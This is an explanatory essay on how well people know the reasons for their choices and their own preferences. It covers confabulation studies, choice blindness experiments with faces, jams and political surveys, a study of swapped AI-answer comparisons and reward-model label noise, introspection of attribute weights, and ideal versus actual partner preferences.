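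The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none, and a negative number means that one tends to rise as the other falls.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers' reports closely matched those of observers who had never seen the file. The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that a good academic record should count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report doesn't show inner awareness of a cause unless it is more accurate than an observer's would be.

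That standard is sensible, but the experiment is a weak way to apply it. Each correlation compares only five pairs of numbers, one pair for each fact, and every number is a group average. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers warm to the applicant and the other half cool to her, and every reader reported this correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be close to zero, and the averages would not show that each reader was right. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) object that Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies. They reanalyzed this one and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes.

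Agreement with observers is also weaker evidence of a shared belief than it seems, because an observer may instead imagine herself in the situation and see what she would do. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found that people could correctly predict the preference for the rightmost object if they had enough information to imagine the choice.

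Smith and Miller also complain that nothing could prove Nisbett and Wilson wrong. The complaint has some force, because Nisbett and Wilson had said in advance that a person might sometimes beat observers through other private knowledge, such as remembering that he loathes strangers who slap him on the back. On their view he still has no access to the process that produced his reaction. The observer test could still go against them, and it has done so since. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite three studies from the 1980s in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers did. But the complaint matters less than both sides suppose for someone like Ruth. If she knows from long experience that dark kitchens depress her, she knows something about her reasons that her friend doesn't, whether or not that counts as access to a process.

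### Position, or the order of looking

The stockings result has a more charitable reading, which Newell and Shanks credit to Smith and Miller. People usually look along a row from left to right, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new pair if it is no worse. If the pairs are identical, she will choose the rightmost one. Position affects her choice only by determining which pair she looks at last. She judges the pairs by quality, so she is correct to cite quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. In their terms, a question about position does not concern information relevant to the decision.

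The reading is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is true of these shoppers. If they had all followed the rule strictly, all of them would have chosen the last pair, but only 40 per cent did. Newell and Shanks say that proving an unconscious influence would require finding shoppers who deny comparing the pairs in order, and that Nisbett and Wilson never asked about this. As a result, there are also no reports from shoppers confirming that they did compare the pairs that way.

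Follow-up studies make the mechanism even less certain. Kuehberger and colleagues found a preference for the rightmost item in only one spatial arrangement, and another team, working with athletic socks, found it only when people were in a hurry. In Californian supermarkets, shoppers faced with four rows of the same product took 71 per cent of their items from the middle two. Nakajima and colleagues repeated that study in Japan and found a mild preference for the right, with 29 per cent of items coming from the rightmost of four rows and 21 per cent from the leftmost. They suspect that which hand people use matters more than where they look. In a mock shop, Nakajima and others had encouraged people to use one hand by wrapping a blood-pressure cuff round the other arm. People using their right hand took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and people using their left hand took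 63 per cent from the leftmost. Nobody had asked these people to judge quality, so the preference in the stocking study may have had a different cause. But if a shopper took the pair nearest her hand and then gave its knit as her reason, she would be confabulating.

Bortolotti separates these possibilities with imaginary shoppers who all say that they chose the brightest pair. Sylvia came to believe that the rightmost pair was brightest and chose it for that reason, so she explains her choice correctly but is wrong about the stockings. Roberto chose his pair because of its position and invented the brightness afterwards. Bortolotti thinks that most of the real shoppers were like Roberto, but adds that even Sylvia may not know that the pair's position made it look brighter to her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that this sort of ignorance is not a failure of introspection, because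 people introspect only the decision process and not the things that cause it. This defence narrows what introspection is supposed to reveal. When Ruth's friend asks "why?", the friend could mean either the process or its causes. Ruth may be right that she weighed the light, yet not know that she weighed it so heavily because she had just come out of a basement.

The same defence does not work for Maier's cord experiment. The people who credited the useless hint were not reporting a nearer cause, since it helped no one. The only excuse left is that they took his question as a request for a plausible answer.

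Newell and Shanks go further and conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in general. They think that many experiments ask people too late, too vaguely or about the wrong thing, and that people show more insight when asked better questions. In one study, doctors tried to pick out charts of their own prescribing habits from those of their colleagues, ten months after making the decisions. Each doctor chose three charts out of twelve, and their own was among them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the criticism of the measurements but argue that the review understates the evidence for unconscious influence. Given that criticism, not every failure to name a cause can be treated as a confabulation, but the clear cases remain, and the doctors still missed their own chart about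 half the time.

### Which of Ruth's answers is in doubt

Ruth's friend therefore has reason to take "the light" as a plausible suggestion from someone who knows Ruth well. It deserves more trust if the light was obvious and the kind of thing that sways people, and less if the real cause was something as unlikely as the order of the viewings. Nisbett and Wilson would agree with most of this, since they say that people will usually be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals.

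They also think that people know a great deal about themselves that others do not, including what they are attending to, what they plan and how they rate things. The shoppers could be wrong about why they preferred a pair and still know which one they preferred. The 1977 paper also contains some evidence that casts doubt on this kind of knowledge. George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on busing pupils to integrate schools, then had a well-prepared student argue against them in a group. Most of those who had favoured busing changed sides. When they tried to recall their original opinion, on average they remembered having opposed busing, even though they knew the experimenters would check. Nothing suggests that they were also wrong about their opinion at the time they were asked. In another experiment, people who had agreed to electric shocks for a poor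 reason showed weaker bodily reactions to them, but did not report significantly less pain. They may have failed to notice that the shocks hurt less, or the pain may have stayed the same while their bodies reacted less.

The researchers in these experiments didn't ask anyone what kind of state a preference is. Perhaps people rely on shared beliefs to answer that question too, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers's account of self-knowledge would suggest, but these experiments don't show it. The researchers also didn't alter people's choices, whereas later psychologists secretly swapped the chosen option for another to see whether people would notice.

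## Failing to notice that one's choice was swapped

Nisbett and Wilson showed that shoppers as a group leaned towards the right-hand stockings, but could not show that any one shopper had given the wrong reason. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show this for individuals. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen, he handed them the other photograph instead.

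*Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006) explains the trick, which a professional magician helped develop. For a swap, the experimenter held two cards in each hand, one visible and the other hidden behind it. The visible card had a black back, and the hidden card showed the other woman's face. He laid the cards face down on a black tabletop and slid the hidden card across to the participant. The visible card stayed behind, its back blending into the tabletop, until his sleeve swept it out of sight. The participant lost sight of the face for about two seconds, then picked up the card and explained why she preferred the woman she had just turned down.

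Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter fumbled it. The other 118 were shown 354 swaps in total and noticed 46 (13 per cent) at the time. Afterwards the experimenters asked whether anything had seemed odd, then described the swaps and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed pick out the suspicious photographs. Even counting people who also picked out photographs that had not been swapped, participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but it made no difference whether the two faces were fairly similar or quite different. The researchers used the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice that the option presented as one's choice is not the one chosen.

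Before revealing the trick, the experimenters described it as an imaginary experiment to those who had noticed nothing, and 84 per cent said that they would have spotted the switch. In an earlier version on a computer screen, an eye tracker confirmed that people looked at the faces both before and after choosing, yet they noticed only 37 per cent of the swaps. The participants had no reason to check for swaps, and Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most would have caught them immediately if that had been their task.

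### Reasons for choosing the other face

Some of the explanations must have been false. One participant who had chosen a blonde said it was because she had dark hair. This is better evidence of confabulation than anything the stocking shoppers said, because dark hair cannot have been the reason for choosing a blonde. Other answers fitted only the original face. A participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen the woman for her smile, so some memory of the real choice had survived the swap. Answers such as "she has a nice face" could describe either woman.

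The researchers also compared these explanations with those people gave for faces they had actually chosen. Raters who did not know which was which scored the answers for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference. People were no more likely to laugh or to have no answer after a swap. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5 per cent of the answers. Johansson and others made a similar comparison in 2006 and again found very few differences.

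The similarity between the reasons people give with and without a swap does not show that they invent their ordinary reasons too. People spend forged banknotes as confidently as real ones, so confidence is a poor test for forgery, but it doesn't follow that most banknotes are forged. Johansson and colleagues mention the idea that ordinary reasons are also invented only as a "radical reading" of their results. *A first person access* presents it as their conclusion, saying that even without a swap, people put into words what they believe they did, and not how they actually went about it. A modest difference between the two sets of answers would also have been hard to detect, because the answers averaged under 40 characters, or about seven words, and varied greatly in length. The similarity does mean that Ruth's friend can't tell from how fluently she talks about the kitchen whether the light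 had anything to do with her choice.

### Jam, tea and politics

Strangers' faces may be a special case, because people see them as wholes and find them hard to describe. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, therefore set up a tasting stall in a Swedish supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams, said which they preferred, then were asked to taste their favourite again and explain what they liked about it. They did the same with two teas, which they smelled instead of tasting. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn it over while putting it down and serve the rejected jam from what looked like the same jar.

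Researchers swapped either the jam or the tea that each of 180 shoppers had chosen, and about 14 per cent of the shoppers objected at once. The total rose to about a third when the researchers included people who said later that they had noticed, and people who had only remarked that the second taste was stronger or sweeter. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, fewer than half noticed by any of these measures. The shoppers rated the samples as easy to tell apart (7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea), whether or not the samples had been swapped.

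People notice swapped opinions more often than swapped jams, but they still miss many of them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had people in Sweden rate their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale. They secretly replaced two of the statements with their opposites, left the ratings unchanged, and asked people to explain their views. At the time, people spotted about a third of the reversals of general principles and nearly half of those about issues then in the news. Overall, 69 per cent of people accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own. They were more likely to notice a reversal if they had felt strongly about the statement, but they missed 31 per cent of reversals even where they had given the most extreme rating.

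The same group used the method during the 2010 Swedish election campaign, as Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) describe in *Preference Change through Choice*. They stopped people in the street, asked how they meant to vote, and had them fill in a twelve-question survey on matters such as petrol tax, where the left and right coalitions disagreed. While a participant wrote, the experimenter filled in a second set of answers that leaned the other way, then stuck it over the first. People noticed only 20 per cent of the altered answers, and often argued fluently for the rest. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 91 per cent accepted a total that put them on the opposite political side.

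When participants were asked again how they would vote, 10 per cent had moved from one coalition to the other. Another 22 per cent had gone from a definite choice to undecided, 3 per cent had gone from undecided to a definite choice, and 10 per cent had become noticeably less sure. About 12 per cent had been undecided all along. Roughly 43 per cent kept to their original intention, although nearly everyone had just agreed with a score sheet that favoured the other side. The researchers stress how many voters were open to change, and the shift is striking for a conversation of a few minutes. But these were stated intentions, not votes, and far more people accepted the false total than changed their coalition because of it.

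### What people choose afterwards

A swap can also affect what people choose next. In a follow-up to the face experiment, participants chose between the same pairs a second time. They picked the same face as before 93 per cent of the time when the photographs had not been swapped, but only 56 per cent of the time after a swap. They also rated the face they had been led to think they liked above the one they had actually picked, and still did so when they later saw the faces one at a time.

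Political opinions can shift in a similar way. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) gave people false feedback about their answers to political questions. Those who accepted it shifted their later answers toward the false ones, and the shift was still present after a week. It was much larger among people who had to give reasons for the false answer than among those who only acknowledged it.

Psychologists had believed since the 1950s that choosing a thing makes people like it more. In a typical experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. The usual explanation is that people feel uneasy about giving up the rejected item's good points and reduce that unease by revising their opinions.

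In 2008 Chen argued that this pattern would appear even if choosing had no effect on preferences. Suppose Ruth likes Greece slightly more than Thailand as a holiday destination. Her real opinions are 4.3 and 3.7 on a six-point scale, but her ratings vary, and at first she rates both 4. She then chooses Greece. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 4.3 and 3.7. The gap has grown from zero to 0.6 in favour of Greece, though her opinion has not changed. Her choice revealed a preference that the first ratings were too rough to detect. Brehm made the problem worse by discarding the 21 per cent of participants whose choices contradicted their first ratings. This removed people with weak preferences from the group that made choices, but not from the comparison group.

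Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had people choose blind so that existing preferences could not guide their choices. Twenty-one volunteers rated 80 holiday destinations. The researchers then told them that two destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and that they should pick the one on the left or the right. In fact, only strings of symbols appeared. After each pick, the screen showed two destinations, with a star over the one the volunteer had supposedly chosen. The volunteers then rated the starred destinations higher than before, but their ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two further experiments, a computer openly made the choice, and no ratings changed.

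So believing that one has chosen something can make one like it more, though the effect here was small (about a tenth of a point on the six-point scale) and the holidays were imaginary. The swapped faces are a harder test, because participants there had already picked the other option. Chen's objection does not apply to them either, because if the second choice only revealed what people had preferred all along, they should have gone back to the face they picked first.

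### Swapping AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the swap on the kind of comparison task that produces training data for reward models. Fifty people recruited online each compared twenty pairs of an AI assistant's answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same request. After a choice, the next page sometimes showed the preferred answer and asked the participant to justify it. On four trials per person, it instead showed the rejected answer, labelled as the participant's own selection. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91 per cent unreported, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

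One participant compared explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose one about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, and quoted the part about brightness.

This was not the usual response, however. Of the 182 justifications that came without an objection, 42 described the swapped answer, 69 described the answer that the person had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). About 62 per cent of the traceable justifications therefore matched the original choice. Wu suggests that these people had some memory of their choice but couldn't say that anything was wrong. They may also have written from memory without rereading the page. Anyone who did so failed to notice the swap,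 but did not adopt a new preference or invent reasons for one. The sorting is somewhat uncertain, since language models did most of it, and a second round of checking moved 13 justifications out of the group that described the swapped answer.

Wu concludes that choice blindness threatens AI training because annotators who let a swap pass produce a "corrupted training signal", but the experiment does not support this. A participant first clicked on the answer she thought better, and the website then showed her the wrong one as her choice. In ordinary annotation, the click is the label, and the system has stored it before anyone could be misled about it. If she later defends the wrong answer, the stored label is no worse. Also, nobody swaps the answers outside the experiment.

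The problem could arise in practice if, for example, a company asked annotators to confirm or revise their choices on a later page and a software fault displayed the wrong answer there. Annotators would be poor at catching the error, if these fifty are any guide. Wu has a better reason for doubting the labels, which doesn't depend on swaps. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50. Many of these comparisons must have been close calls or matters of taste, so a developer can learn little from one person's choice about which answer people in general prefer.

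Wu's other main experiment measured how wrong labels affect a reward model, whatever their source. Wu reversed a share of the labels in a large public dataset and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. Reversing about 16 per cent of the labels halved the smaller model's average gap in score between better and worse answers, while the larger model's gap halved at about 33 per cent. But the usual test, accuracy, which is how often the model scores the preferred answer higher, barely showed the damage. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

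Reversing 30 per cent of the labels did far more harm when Wu picked the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. When half of all labels were randomly reversed, using the reward model to select the best of 64 answers was no better than picking one at random, even though its scores for the selected answers kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Developers have reason to worry about wrong labels, but the 91 per cent from the swap experiment is not an estimate of how many of their labels are wrong.

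### Wrong about the choice, or right about a new one

Suppose the letting agent emails Ruth a photograph of "the kitchen you liked", but attaches one from a different flat. Ruth doesn't notice, and replies that she loves the tiles. On one reading, she still prefers the canal kitchen and is mistaken about her own preference. On the other, the email has led her to prefer the kitchen with the tiles. She is then right about what she prefers now, but doesn't realise that she preferred a different kitchen yesterday.

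The difference matters for self-knowledge. If people make errors about their choices, they can be wrong about what they want even as they say it. If what they want changes, they know what they want now but are mistaken about the past. In one of the early computer experiments, Johansson and his collaborators gave people a surprise memory test at the end, and people tended to remember the swapped option as the one they had originally preferred.

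The later choices favour the idea that preferences change. If the participants had only been confused about which face they liked, they should have gone back to the one they first chose when they saw the pair again, and often they did not. It is also sensible to believe people who sincerely say what they prefer unless there is evidence against them, and an earlier choice is weak evidence because people often change their minds.

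But the change cannot have been complete. After a swap, people still chose the original face 56 per cent of the time. If they noticed a quarter of these swaps, and everyone who noticed went back to the original face, then about four in ten of those who didn't notice also went back to it. Some of them may never have come to prefer the swapped face, in which case they were wrong when they defended it.

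The timing of any change in preference is also unclear, because people made the second choice after explaining the first. Strandberg's result suggests that giving reasons helps cause the change. If so, a participant might start explaining her choice in error, while she still prefers the other woman, and come to prefer the one in her hand by the time she finishes. Testing preferences after participants see the card but before they explain the choice would help settle this.

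On Johansson's account, both readings assume too much. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people understand themselves much as they understand others, by working out what a sensible person who acted that way would want. Something in the participant's brain compared the faces and led her to point to one, but it need not have stored a detailed intention that she could later check against the card. She takes the card in her hand to be the one she pointed to, infers that she must like the face on it, and looks for reasons.

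*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) supports this account. It found that people rejected the face they wanted, with great confidence, when they had reached it by an incorrect action. The participants seem to have relied more on what they had done than on the face itself, and their later preferences also changed. Still, the account can't be true of everyone on every trial. The participant who mentioned a smile while looking at a solemn face had kept something of the original choice, and so had many of Wu's annotators.

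### Noticing without saying so

Some people who did not object to a swap had probably noticed it. Wu cites pupil-size measurements by Grassi and colleagues (2025) which suggest that people register some of the swaps they do not report. In Wu's own experiment, nine people did not object to any swap but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the person's written justification said that the answer was not the one they had chosen, so anyone who felt uneasy but carried on counted as having missed it. The 91 per cent is therefore the share of swaps to which people did not object, and the share they failed to notice could be much lower.

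The face experiment has a similar weakness. About half of the detections came to light only in the interview afterwards, and the researchers would have recorded just one of these if they had stopped at the opening question. People evidently don't volunteer such things, perhaps because they thought they had made the mistake themselves or felt awkward about accusing a scientist of handing them the wrong card. A 2025 paper by Marchant and colleagues, which Wu also cites, reports that signs of an incompetent experimenter influence choice blindness, so trust appears to play a part.

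Hall and colleagues reply that they told shoppers about the trick before asking a final time whether they had noticed it, so politeness or a wish to look observant should have led shoppers to say yes. Many participants were also astonished to hear about the swaps, which seems unlikely to have been faked. And if shoppers had privately noticed a swap, their confidence ratings should have been somewhat lower, but they were as confident after a swap they didn't report as after a second tasting without a swap.

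These are good replies to the suggestion that everyone was pretending. They are weaker against the possibility that people faintly sensed something was wrong but dismissed it before it became a belief. One supermarket result is also hard to interpret. Half the shoppers knew they would take home whichever product they chose, which ought to have made them more careful. But in the tea test only 20 per cent of them noticed the swap, compared with 46 per cent of those who were promised nothing. Hall and colleagues think it more likely that shoppers without a gift overstated what they had noticed, but they admit that the gift may have made people less willing to complain.

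### Wants that nobody has swapped

The participants in these experiments mostly had little at stake. They had first seen the faces a few seconds earlier and would probably never see them again. People also seem more likely to notice a swap when their preference is strong. Shoppers who noticed a jam swap had rated the two jams further apart than those who missed it, though this was not true of tea, and people who gave extreme moral ratings noticed about two-thirds of the reversals. Someone who barely prefers one jam to another doesn't show much lack of self-knowledge by missing a swap.

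The researchers accept that the effect has limits. Hall and colleagues imagine a minister who swaps the groom at the altar by sleight of hand, and agree that everyone would notice. Johansson and colleagues borrow an example from the comedian Eddie Izzard, whose inquisitor offers heretics a choice of "cake or death", and say that no psychological trick could shift that preference. They also describe experiments in which the amount people would pay to avoid a particular pain could double within minutes, depending on what else was on offer. But given two pains and a fixed sum of money, people consistently paid more to avoid the worse one, so they did know which pain they wanted to avoid more.

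No experimenter has taken a want such as a hungry person's wish to eat, a parent's wish to see a child recover or an ambition pursued for years, and presented its opposite as the person's own. The election study comes closest, since many voters have supported the same side for a long time. Most of those who accepted the reversed score did not change sides. Ruth might well defend the wrong tiles in an email. But she has visited the canal flat twice and reopened the listing every evening for a week, and nothing in these experiments suggests that she would accept the keys to a different flat without objecting.

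## When people do know what they value

The experiments with stockings and swapped photographs show that people can be wrong about their choices, but they don't show how often people are right. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tried to measure how much people know about one common kind of decision, in which they weigh several features of each option, as Ruth did when she compared six flats.

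### A hundred choices between homes

Each participant made 100 choices between two imaginary rental homes. A table described both homes on nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The researchers asked them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them that they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature. They also said how well each of three shortcuts described what they had done: going by a single feature, treating all the features that mattered as equally important, and noting which home was better on a feature but not by how much.

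The researchers then worked out from the choices how much weight each feature had carried. Suppose Ruth is choosing between flats that differ only in size, light and quiet, each scored from 0 to 1. Flat A is large and dark (1 for size, 0.2 for light, 0.5 for quiet), and flat B is small and bright (0.4, 0.9 and 0.5). If her weights are 0.8 for size, 0.5 for light and 0.2 for quiet, flat A totals 1.0 (0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) and flat B totals 0.87, so she will probably take flat A. If her weights were 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, the totals would be 0.93 and 1.20, and she would probably take flat B. A single choice could be a slip, but over 100 choices a computer can find the weights that best explain what she did. It can also test whether one of the short cuts explains her choices better.

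Now suppose that the first set of weights fits Ruth's choices, but she reports the second set:

| | Size | Light | Quiet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that fit her choices | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weights she reports | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To get the correlation, we first subtract each row's average from its entries, which leaves 0.3, 0 and −0.3 in the first row and 0, 0.3 and −0.3 in the second. Multiplying the two numbers in each column and adding the results gives 0.09. The squares of the numbers in each row add up to 0.18. The correlation is 0.09 divided by the square root of 0.18 × 0.18, which is 0.5. Ruth knows that quiet matters least to her, but she thinks light matters more than size when the reverse is true. If she had reported 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the correlation would have been 1, even though each number is 0.1 too high. Morris and colleagues therefore also measured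 the average gap between reported and fitted weights, which was between 0.12 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Two runs of the experiment used homes, and one used real films and required participants to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
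| Average without people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who named the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the home studies based their choices on a single feature, so they could score close to 1 just by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the averages only a little (third row). People were less accurate about how they had combined the features. The short cuts allow six possible methods, including one that uses none of them, so guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time. Participants were right two to three times as often, but more than half still named the wrong method.

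Only about 40 per cent of participants weighed the features fully, without short cuts. In earlier studies of this kind, researchers assumed that everyone did, so they probably misjudged how much people knew about their own choices.

The results would have surprised most specialists. The researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the specialists predicted the share of people who would name the correct method almost exactly.

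### Choosers and paid observers

People can report accurately what matters to them without introspection, by inferring it from their own choices as an observer could. To test this, the researchers paired new participants, the observers, with earlier ones, the choosers. Each observer saw all 100 of a chooser's decisions, clicked on the option the chooser had picked each time, and then answered the same questions about how the chooser had decided. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy, which the choosers had not.

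The choosers still did better, with average correlations of 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films, against about 0.63 and 0.32 for the observers. Choosers were also more likely to name the right method. Unlike Nisbett and Bellows's study of the job applicant's file, this study compared each person's report with her own choices, and it gave the observers far more information.

Morris and colleagues think the choosers probably had an advantage because they could introspect, but accept that they haven't proved it. A chooser might instead have remembered looking for a home, or have known that she hates small rooms. The researchers reply that people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate. Observers of a similar age and background to their chooser were no more accurate either, though they should have been if choosers relied on beliefs common among people like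 them. The second reply is weak, because two women of the same age from the same town can feel differently about small rooms.

A modest kind of introspection could also explain much of the advantage. Someone facing 100 similar tables may settle on a rule, such as "take the bigger one unless the traffic is terrible", and remember it afterwards. She would then have private knowledge of how she chose, but not of any influence that never became part of the rule.

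### What the tables made easy

The tables listed every feature that could differ between the homes, so participants only had to say how much each one had influenced their choices, without having to discover what the possible influences were. The stocking shoppers had a harder task, because they did not think of a stocking's place on the table as a feature. People could therefore know well how much weight they give to listed features and still miss an influence that nobody had listed. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this by adding subtle visual cues that change how people choose, then asking whether people can report the change.

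The sample also favoured attentive people, because the researchers dropped about a fifth of their recruits for reasons such as misunderstanding the questions or admitting they had paid little attention. Even among the rest, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Differences in method, understanding of the questions and how well the model fitted explained at most about a quarter of this variation. None of the other measures they tried, including reasoning ability and people's ratings of their own self-insight, reliably predicted accuracy. Some of the variation must be noise, since each person's correlation rests on only nine pairs of numbers.

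*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) had already used a similar method with fewer choices. People made 14 choices among three homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners, described on six features. For each feature, the researchers checked whether the people who gave it more weight in their choices also said that they did. The average correlation was about 0.5 in all four areas. This is lower than 0.80, but the two figures measure different things, and 14 choices give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights. Even simulated choosers who knew their own weights perfectly had correlations of only 0.59 to 0.65.

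They also tested whether people's reports could predict later choices. In one study, people came back a day or two later and chose among new homes. The weights they had reported the first time predicted 82 per cent of these choices, and the weights fitted to their earlier choices predicted 84 per cent. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. Asking people what mattered to them was therefore almost as useful as analysing what they had done. (Other researchers have since used the attribute-weight method on language models.)

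### Ideal partners and real ones

When people meet someone new, they don't get a list of that person's traits. Eastwick and Finkel (2008), in *Sex differences in mate preferences revisited*, asked people to describe their ideal partner, then recorded whom they desired at a speed-dating event, where people go on a series of very short dates. Men said they cared more about looks than women said they did, and women said they cared more about earning prospects than men said they did. But people's stated ideals did not predict what attracted them at the event.

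Eastwick later combined the results of many studies. According to UT Austin's *Review of research calls into question sex differences* (2013), looks matter more to men than to women when people judge someone they have never met, such as from an online profile, but the difference disappears once they have met face to face. A dating profile is much like one of the tables of homes, so people's ideals may match fairly well how they respond to descriptions.

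In *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages*, Li, Yong and colleagues dispute the speed-dating result. One of them says in *Do men and women really look for different things*, an ASU news report, that men of very low status and very unattractive women may be rare at such events. If people mainly want to avoid partners like these, that preference will hardly show at an event with few of them. When the researchers corrected for this, people's choices came closer to their stated ideals.

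The largest study since then supports neither side completely. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable 35 qualities were in an ideal partner. They then rated their actual partner on the same qualities or, if single, the person they would most like to be with. They also reported how strongly they felt about that person. A quality's stated importance was its average desirability rating in an ideal partner. Its revealed importance was how strongly people's ratings of the person on that quality correlated with their feelings about the person.

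The two rankings mostly agreed, with a correlation of about 0.85. Loyalty came first in what people said they wanted and second in what was associated with their feelings, and few people wanted someone disorganised by either measure. But "a good lover" rose from 12th to first, "smells good" from 15th to fourth and "sexy" from 19th to sixth. "A good listener" fell from fifth to 14th, and "patient" from tenth to 18th. Women placed looks about 13 ranks too low on average, and men about six.

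Some of these gaps may not be errors of self-knowledge. Being in love may make people think their partner smells good, and the survey can't distinguish this from people falling in love partly because of the smell. This problem is less likely to affect a quality such as having a good job.

Agreement between the rankings also shows only that people know what is attractive in general, which they could have learned from films or friends. The evidence that individuals know their own tastes is much weaker. The average participant gave romantic ratings about 0.27 standard deviations higher to a partner who stood one standard deviation higher on a typical quality. For participants whose stated ideal for that quality was one standard deviation above average, the increase was only slightly larger, at about 0.31. The difference was greater for religion, on which people's tastes vary widely.

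The result was stronger when the researchers looked at all 35 qualities together. After removing what people generally want, they checked whether each person felt more strongly about a partner who matched her own unusual preferences. The effect was 0.19, or 0.11 after they allowed for how well the partner fitted the general ideal. Fitting the general ideal had an effect of 0.34, about three times as large as the 0.11 for unusual preferences.

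So we can learn something from people's distinctive ideals, but not much. One reason may be that people differ little in how strongly a given quality moves them. When participants rated four people each, these differences accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in their feelings. Another may be that people had already used their ideals when deciding whom to go out with. Those who wanted more of a quality tended to see more of it in their partner (an average correlation of 0.33), but they may have adjusted their ideals or their view of the partner to fit. However, participants supplied all the ratings themselves, and Eastwick and colleagues expect the effects to shrink if partners describe their own qualities.

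Newer surveys that ask only about ideals can't settle the matter. Li, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Relational Consensus and Gendered Differentiation*, asked 4,704 Chinese undergraduates for their top three criteria in a partner, and 82.4 per cent gave first place to a quality that helps sustain a relationship. That is good evidence of what the students think they want, but it does not show whom they would fall for.

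### Predicting how much something will please

People can also know what they want and be disappointed when they get it. In another of their experiments, Cash and Oppenheimer had people choose one of three pop songs from descriptions that gave details such as tempo, length and decade. The participants then listened to all three. Excluding those whose ratings tied for first place, only 40 per cent gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The rest rated their chosen song 27 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than their favourite. This was partly because tempo and length reveal little about whether a song is good. But people often choose films, holidays and flats from descriptions that are no more useful.

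Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. Studies usually find, according to *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, that people expect events such as a promotion or an election defeat to affect them more strongly, and for longer, than they do. The errors can be small. In an experiment in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people made an offer and predicted how they would feel if it succeeded or failed. Those whose offers succeeded had predicted a pleasure of 6.94 and reported 6.34. Those whose offers failed had predicted a displeasure of 6.01 and reported 5.52. Both groups correctly predicted whether they would be pleased or displeased, but overestimated the strength of the feeling by about half a point.

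People can mispredict their feelings even a few minutes ahead. *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* describes a study in which people predicted their feelings just before a five-minute conversation and reported them just after it. The predictions and reports differed greatly.

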